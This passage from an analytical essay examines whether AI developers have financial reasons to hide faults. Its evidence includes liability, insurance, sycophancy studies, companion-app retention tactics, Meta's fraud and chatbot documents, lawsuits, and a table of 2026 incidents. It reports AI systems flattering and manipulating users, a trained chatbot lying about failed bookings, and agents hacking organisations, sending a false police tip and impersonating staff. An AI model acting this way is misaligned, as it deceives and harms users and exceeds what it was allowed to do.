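The largest developers can afford to pay for ordinary harms, so their share of the loss depends on how often victims can prove that the system caused the harm and that the developer is legally responsible. If victims recover their losses in one case out of ten, a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars still bears only 10% of the harm. A small developer's share can also be limited by its assets. A company worth $50 million could bear at most 5% of a $1 billion harm, even if every victim won.

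Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model what happens when firms bear only part of the damage, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their model runs over many periods and several sectors of the economy, but its central comparison fits into one line. Let g be what a firm gains by adopting a new technology, p the chance that it turns out to be dangerous, and D the damage it would then do. The firm again bears a share s:

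the firm adopts if g > s·p·D, but society benefits only if g > p·D

Suppose a firm would gain $3 billion by releasing an AI system now instead of waiting, but doing so has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would be better off if the firm waited. But a firm that bears only a tenth of the damage expects to lose $1 billion, so it goes ahead.

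Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, because it learns more about the danger over time. Their paper does not model reporting. But if developers hold most of the evidence about p, society learns only as fast as they share it. A firm with a small s and a large g has a reason to share slowly, since a higher estimate of p could lead a regulator to stop it.

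The firms in this model and the earlier example care only about money. Real developers may have other aims. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and an independent trust elects four of the company's seven directors, so outside shareholders could not outvote the founders if they disclosed a fault that lowered the share price. Zvi questions how far they would put other aims ahead of money. He reads the S-1 as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

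### What insurance covers

AI developers have much less insurance than airlines do. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025. The figure comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI was considering setting aside some investor money to cover lawsuits, and Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

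Anthropic says in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than all insurers together could. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the company's warning that the market for AI insurance is "nascent and evolving", so Anthropic may be unable to buy some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, or at all.

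When a developer can afford to pay for a harm, this lack of insurance increases its share of the loss. OpenAI, for example, would have to pay most of a $1 billion judgment itself. A developer in that position has a stronger financial motive to prevent moderate harms than it would if insurance covered them.

Businesses that use AI systems can also bear the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the current arrangement as mostly "silent coverage", in which existing policies pay for harm done by AI because they don't exclude it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in replacing this arrangement with dedicated policies. Insurers have begun to write exclusions. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability filings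 across 49 states by mid-2026. These filings do not show how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion without putting it in every policy.

Dedicated AI insurance policies also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Such a policy may not cover the unexpected behaviour that led a firm to insure its AI agent. If the firm can't recover its loss from the developer either, it bears the loss even though it couldn't inspect the model.

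### Revenue and valuation after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations. If customers and investors punish developers for such failures, signs might appear in the companies' finances over the following months.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (November) |
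| OpenAI, quarterly revenue | about $6.7 billion (second quarter) | about $10 billion (third quarter) |
| Anthropic, valuation | possibly over $1 trillion (June forecast) | $1.1 trillion on issued shares, $1.5 trillion fully diluted (November) |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | about $11.5 billion (second quarter) | $17.0 billion (third quarter) |

The OpenAI valuations come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report that cites unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the November figure on television. OpenAI's revenue growth is less certain. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports growth of about 50% in the third quarter without naming a source. Journal du Net reports that Friar said the business grew 70%, which may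 be a different measure.

The figure for Anthropic's revenue comes from the company's own filings. The June forecast of its value is a remark in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) about what a listing might bring. The shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Growth in demand for AI could easily hide a loss of customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140% between the first and second quarters and by 47% between the second and third, so growth slowed after July. But Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to customers finding Anthropic's models worse than OpenAI's for a while. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, grew at least as fast as Anthropic.

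OpenAI also settled for a lower valuation than the $1.4 trillion it had first sought. Nairametrics links this to investors' worries about spending on data centres. The incidents may have added to those worries, but comparing figures months apart can't separate the two effects. An event study can't either, because neither company had publicly traded shares in July. The figures show at most that the incidents did not stop either company from growing very fast.

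### Event studies of AI failures

Researchers have measured what AI failures cost publicly listed companies, though many of these companies used AI and did not develop it. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services and found that they reduced the companies' market value, with larger falls for small companies and more recent events. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. If that order holds for AI developers, investors give them more reason to fix inaccuracy than to fix safety problems.

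*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that the shares of five American financial firms fell by an average of 21% after AI incidents, much more than any of the average losses in the airline studies. With only five firms, a single firm with other bad news in the same weeks could account for most of that average. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which suggests that investors mostly blamed the firm involved.

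Rivals complicate these measurements. The Brattle Group's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's share price, an index that includes AMD rises too, and a study that compares Intel with that index will exaggerate Intel's loss.

### When one developer's failure hurts the others

Customers can switch between AI developers quickly, so a developer may gain when a rival fails. Anthropic's experience over the summer shows that customers do switch when they prefer another company's models. No comparable switching is visible after the July incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic each had one, so customers who wanted to leave OpenAI over safety would not obviously have chosen Anthropic.

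Avin and colleagues warn that a failure could also make people trust all AI systems less, and that society would then lose the benefits of systems that work well.

Insurance may already make AI developers share the consequences of one another's failures. An exclusion for generative AI applies whichever company made the model, so one developer's expensive failure can make it harder for every developer's customers to get cover. Trout and colleagues compare this with what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, stopping construction projects and grounding aircraft. They think an AI disaster that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers reacted in the same way. In this hypothetical scenario, even a developer with a perfect record would lose business.

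Courts and governments may not distinguish much between developers either. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers together of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. New rules after a disaster would probably also apply to the whole industry, although the largest companies could more easily afford to comply.

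All of this gives developers more reason to want their rivals to be careful than to want them to be open. The public, insurers and regulators react to the failures they hear about, so a developer that discloses a near miss could bring a backlash on companies that had nothing to do with it. Those companies may prefer that the developer tell only them. Airlines solved part of this problem by pooling their data anonymously.

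### Sharing everyone's fate

The best objection to this argument is that it leaves out the harm many developers say they fear most. In 2023 Altman, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic repeats in its S-1 that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In a September 2026 essay that Moran quotes, Amodei argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

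If they are right, an AI engineer shares the danger from her own mistakes, as a pilot does, and so does everyone she knows. Selling her shares when a lock-up ends would not remove that danger, and neither insurance nor bankruptcy would protect her from it. People who believe this should want to hear about every warning sign at every company and be willing to share those from their own.

The objection holds for prevention. Someone who thinks an AI system might kill them has a strong reason to build it carefully, or not to build it. Whether they have a similar reason to report a particular fault depends on how much the report would lower the risk.

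In the earlier example, a report that lowered the pilot's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 was worth $142 to him for his own sake, and that value would be no higher if eight billion people would die with him instead of 149. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Ten thousand reports that each lowered it by 1 in 100,000 would remove the danger entirely, so she would have to think a report remarkably important to believe it did even that much. To outweigh the $20,550 that reporting would cost her in the earlier example, a single report would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 700.

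Her concern for others could give her a much stronger reason to report. Even if her report lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10 million, and she gave strangers 1% of the weight she gives herself, the others' lives would add over $100 million to its value. Few people act on calculations like that, and the inequality is probably a poor guide to how anyone thinks about eight billion deaths. But it does show that the objection's force comes from her concern for others. An engineer who was already dying of something else would have almost the same reason to report, so her motive would be conscience more than shared fate.

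Investors can't supply the missing motive to report. Zvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who expects extinction has no better place to put the money, so the share price should hardly fall when extinction becomes more likely. For the same reason, a report that made extinction less likely would do little to raise the share price.

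Distance in time also weakens the motive to report, though perhaps not by much. People neglect dangers that lie decades away, but Amodei calls a year or two valuable, which suggests he thinks the danger is closer than that. A larger difficulty is that warning signs in AI rarely point to a particular disaster. The misread clearance at Dulles was a warning about a specific ridge, but when a model gets around a restriction in a test, nobody knows which later failure it might lead to, if any. Most everyday faults have no plausible connection with extinction.

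Each developer also controls only part of the risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safeguards. If five developers each contributed a fifth of the danger and one became perfectly safe, four-fifths would remain, or more if the others took over its customers.

Fear of catastrophe can give an AI developer a reason to stay silent. Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that it is well placed to deal with AI's risks because it differs from a typical company. A developer that believes this about itself may think that humanity is safer while it stays ahead, and that a disclosure that drives away customers or staff makes extinction more likely. Its rivals may believe the same about themselves. If they are wrong, shared fate doesn't correct the mistake, because each of them sincerely wants to survive.

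The argument applies better to sharing technical warnings among developers. If one company discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive, it can tell the others without losing much of its lead, and doing so lowers the risk from all of them.

Developers have made more limited promises. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would not give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi understands the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone to give the whole field more time. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model it thought unsafe but otherwise keep pace with its rivals, and neither commits the company to telling anyone about a fault.

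In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible risks of AI, so they believed they shared the danger. They asked companies for anonymous reporting channels and for an end to agreements that forbid criticism. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

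## AI products that earn money from the behaviour that harms

An airline never gains from its own crash. It may save money by neglecting an engine, but the neglect doesn't attract passengers. Some AI products, however, attract users through the same behaviour that harms a few of them, so a developer that removes the behaviour may lose users. The income at stake is the term R in the inequality, and in the earlier example R was large enough to keep the AI firm quiet.

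Profit discourages reporting in this way only if the behaviour harms some users and also makes people use the product more. The extra use must raise revenue or help staff meet an internal target, and a report must be likely to lead to a fix that reduces the extra use.

Suppose a companion app has 10 million subscribers who each pay $120 a year, and its flattering manner stops 1% of them from cancelling. The flattery earns $12 million a year. If it also does $100,000 of harm to one subscriber in 10,000, the total harm is $100 million. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm would save $10 million by removing the flattery but lose $12 million in subscriptions, so it makes more money by keeping it. The repair would be profitable only if the firm bore more than 12% of the harm. If R were zero and the repair cost nothing, any share above zero would make the repair profitable.

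### Flattery and user feedback

Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

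The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For some, the model was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and for the rest, as unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. The version of the study published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all, and similar harm to people's willingness to make amends.

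This comparison probably exaggerates how many users a developer would lose by making its model more honest. The second version had to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared flattery with condemnation, and people might mind a balanced adviser much less. The experiment also recorded only whether participants said they would come back, not whether they did.

A model can learn to flatter people, or to encourage harmful behaviour, without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used one model to simulate users who rated a small chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Over repeated rounds, they trained the chatbot to produce more of whatever got a thumbs up. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to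 do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to identify those users from information about their characters, and still gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned instead to talk customers out of booking.

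No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. But the 2% result matters for reporting even if real training seldom goes so badly. Developers judge a new model largely by averages, and a model that harms one user in 50 while pleasing the others may improve the average, so staff may not notice the harm they would need to report.

### Companion apps when users say goodbye

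Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the app's character and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

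In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. This difference is consistent with the idea that how an app earns money affects how it behaves, but a single app can't establish that. It is also unclear from the replies whether anyone designed them, because a model can pick up clingy lines from romantic fiction.

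In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain the increase. However, an extra 82 seconds with an unfamiliar chatbot is a minor harm, and it doesn't show whether a subscriber will renew.

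Another 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. A neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100. Replies in which the chatbot begged or described grabbing the user's arm scored 70 and 74, so these tactics could drive customers away. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A company that wanted to keep its users would therefore keep using that reply and stop the begging and grabbing. Users who don't mind a tactic are unlikely to complain about it, so the company would get few complaints about the tactic that works best.

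### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, but they didn't study developers. OpenAI has described how it came to release a flattering model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

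OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT to the model's training, much as Williams and colleagues had done with simulated users. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the new model did well in automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no test for it that could stop a launch. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' impressions and released the model.

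The testers reported what they had noticed to people who had full power to stop the launch. Their report failed because it was vague and the evidence against it was quantitative. In the inequality, d was low even though the recipients had that power.

The New York Times added to this account in November 2025, drawing on interviews with current and former staff. It reported that people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the tested version too sycophantic. It also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

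A target like that can matter more to an engineer than the company's revenue does. In the earlier example, her share of the revenue lost to a repair was only $50. If her bonus or standing depends on the number of daily users, a report that lowers that number could cost her thousands.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the flattering version of ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday, three days after completing the release. Test users had liked the flattering behaviour, so OpenAI's decision to give it up is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company will always protect engagement.

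OpenAI's first statement about the episode was short. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised that statement as thin, compared the fuller account of 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage. In that account, OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches, even when A/B tests look good. But millions of people had already seen the fault. Admitting it did OpenAI much less harm than revealing a fault that nobody outside had noticed would have done, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would treat a less obvious fault.

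### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures that no outsider could have worked out. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first group at 560,000 people and the second at 1.2 million.

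Publishing these figures was apparently against OpenAI's interest, because it invited alarming headlines and gave lawyers something to quote. No law then required OpenAI to release them, although California had just passed one that will require operators of companion chatbots to report on how they handle suicidal users. Companies that earn money from a behaviour therefore do not always stay silent about it.

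The timing makes the disclosure look less costly. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September the company promised safeguards over the next 120 days. By October it could announce a repair along with the problem, and it said that undesirable responses had become 65% to 80% less frequent. OpenAI had already decided to give up whatever revenue the repair would cost, so R no longer weighed against publishing.

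OpenAI also left out the most awkward number, which is how common bad responses in real conversations had been and still were. It published the percentage by which they had fallen instead. The figures it did publish show how many vulnerable people a fault could reach. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because some people in any group of 800 million will be in crisis.

### Meta's income from fraudulent advertising

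Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented comparison because so many of its internal documents have reached reporters and courts. Reuters obtained a large set of them in 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the resulting articles. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it.

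Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold higher prices, which reduced their advertising but earned Meta more from each advertisement that still ran. Stone said scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly in tests of the higher prices.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. Meta was then earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements it considered riskiest. If the limit applied to gross income, the team could have removed less than 4% of these advertisements by revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's plans give his account some support,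 because they called for cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction far larger than 0.15% of revenue. A hard limit could also be consistent with those plans, because Meta auctions its advertising space and an honest bidder will often replace a banned one at a slightly lower price.

Meta also weighed this income against its legal risk, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, revenue from the riskiest scams almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy.

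Meta's staff still reported the problem to one another. They measured the fraud and warned senior managers about it, and one employee circulated a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer". Two of five advertisers named in one such report were still active more than six months later. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages a week, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Income from fraud seems to have affected how Meta handled reports more than whether people made them.

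Its effect on what Meta told outsiders is easier to see. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue. Staff worked out which search terms Japanese regulators were using in Meta's public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries.

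Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion did protect somebody, but the staff chose their search terms to match what regulators would look for, so the library made it look as if Meta was carrying less fraud than it still was. Similarly, when Medicare stopped paying for certain infections, hospitals changed their bills more than their infection rates.

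Meta's advertising business in China shows how much enforcement could achieve when managers allowed it. Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese revenue came from scams and other banned content, and a special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to one document, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

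Meta took fraud more seriously when fraud threatened its income. In 2022 it told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because such scams could upset advertisers and reduce engagement. When Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, Meta calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there and rushed to verify its advertisers. Its systems then showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries.

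### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's chatbots fit the argument more closely than its advertising does, because the company's own AI produced the harmful behaviour. Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of internal rules that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it, and Stone said it was an error and contradicted the company's policies.

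People who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had declined mentally after a stroke, set out to visit a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. When Reuters published the story that August, Meta had removed the rules that allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic talk with children, but it still let them conduct romantic role play with adults and did not prohibit them from claiming to be real people.

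Many people at Meta must have read those rules, yet the public learned of them from a leak, and of Wongbandue's death because his family gave Reuters the transcripts.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families also sued over the best-known deaths linked to chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion app Character.AI in Florida, alleging that one of its characters had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company told Reuters that it has safeguards for children and reminds users that its characters aren't real people. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, without disclosing the terms.

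The settlements may have cost the companies a great deal, but they avoided trials that would have made internal documents and staff testimony public. A company can therefore bear more of the harm without revealing more about it. In November 2025, while the lawsuits were still under way, Character.AI did give up some business by barring people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

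Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and allege that the chatbot helped him plan his suicide. They later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users engaged. If that is true, it would be the most direct evidence so far that an AI developer reduced safety to increase use. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

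### The social-media trials of 2026

In March 2026, juries found against Meta in two cases. In Los Angeles, a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for an addiction that began in her childhood and damaged her mental health. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In New Mexico, a jury decided that Meta had misled the public about the safety of children on its platforms and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta disputed both verdicts.

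At its 2024 rate of revenue, Meta takes in $4.2 million in about 13 minutes and $375 million in about 20 hours. Neither sum alone would change its calculations much. But thousands of other people, school districts and states have sued over similar harm, so the verdicts matter mainly as an indication of how much Meta may eventually pay in total.

The lawsuits also made internal research public. A filing unsealed in November 2025 in a related federal case describes Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta ended the project without publishing the result, and an employee compared this to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. Stone said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. The filing is the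 plaintiffs' account, and they chose the documents that helped them most.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies since 2022 on subjects including young people's safety.

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers produced old emails in which Zuckerberg set goals for increasing the time people spent in Meta's apps. He testified that the company had since abandoned such goals. The emails are evidence that Meta had internal targets for use, and Project Mercury is evidence that use did some harm. Neither would have become public without a court case.

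This may make companies less willing to look for harm, just as fear of lawsuits gives an airline a reason not to record hazards. If a developer never studies how flattery affects its users, its staff will have less to report.

### Which products the argument fits

Profit from a behaviour does not prove that anyone intended it, just as higher hospital margins on patients with complications did not prove that managers tolerated infections. OpenAI seems to have made GPT-4o more flattering by accident. But a company that discovers a profitable fault by accident also has a reason to stay silent, because it would lose the same income if someone reported the fault as it would if it had designed it.

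How much income a company would lose by curbing the harmful behaviour depends on how it charges. An app that sells advertising earns more from every extra minute of use. Under a flat subscription, extra messages add computing costs but no income. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it so much. A subscription business needs customers to renew, and flattery can help with that even if it makes each customer more expensive to serve. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

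OpenAI said that same month that it didn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, but did pay attention to whether people came back. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised people's intention to come back. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which makes the time people spend there more valuable to the company.

| Product | What extra use is worth | Would harm drive customers away? | Fit |
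|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app with advertising or paid extras | Income from each session | Only if users notice the harm | Close |
| Free chatbot with advertising | Income from each session | Sometimes, as with GPT-4o | Fairly close |
| Chatbot on a flat subscription | Renewals, minus computing costs | Sometimes | Partial |
| Business tool with a charge for each use | Income from each task | Usually, because the customer pays for the errors | Poor |

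Businesses that buy AI models for programming or customer service usually bear the cost of a fault themselves. A developer that charges by usage could earn more if its model did unnecessary work, but a customer who checks the bill can switch to a competitor. In these markets the developer has much the same financial motive as an airline, and R is close to zero for most faults.

The argument doesn't fit the most alarming failures of 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned anything when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. If either company had kept quiet, it would have done so to avoid lawsuits, embarrassment or new rules, not to protect income from the behaviour.

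## What AI developers disclosed in 2026 and what prompted them

OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted to those break-ins, and over the next few months other developers admitted to incidents of the same kind. 2026 brought far more disclosure than one would expect if developers keep quiet because they don't share the fate of the people their systems harm. But much of it came months after the event, and in about half the cases somebody outside the company already knew of the incident or was likely to find out.

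### Eight incidents and their dates

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party heard | When the public heard | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
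| Meta's model hacked a company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Probably Anthropic's disclosure |
| Google's model hacked three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September | An inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| Anthropic's model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police and Anthropic both published |
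| Anthropic's agents submitted 20 US visa applications | Unknown | Late September | Unknown | By 9 October | Anthropic's report, or The New York Times |
| Agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff | October | Unknown | Unknown | October or later | Epoch AI published |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, and the dates for the three organisations come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the dates for Meta, Google and the Medicare portal come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, which puts the notification on 10 September if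 the count starts on the day of the breach. The police's own dates are in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* covers the visa applications, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers the last case.

Nearly all of these incidents happened while a developer or contractor was training or testing a model, so there was no customer to complain. Where the dates in the table are complete enough, readers can use them to calculate the delays in days.

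| Incident | Event to noticing | Noticing to telling the affected party | Telling them to telling the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Anthropic's three organisations (earliest incident) | 85–114 | 3 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 110–140 |
| Medicare portal | 84 for these two stages together | | 14 | 98 |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

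In the three cases with complete dates, at least 80% of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. Once OpenAI or Anthropic knew, it told the affected party in one to nine days. The delays therefore seem much more likely to have happened because the developers weren't checking than because they chose to hide what they knew.

OpenAI may have reported the Medicare breach promptly or withheld it for almost three months, depending on whether it found the breach in early September or in June. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. But OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' use of the internet since July and may well have found the breach only late in that review.

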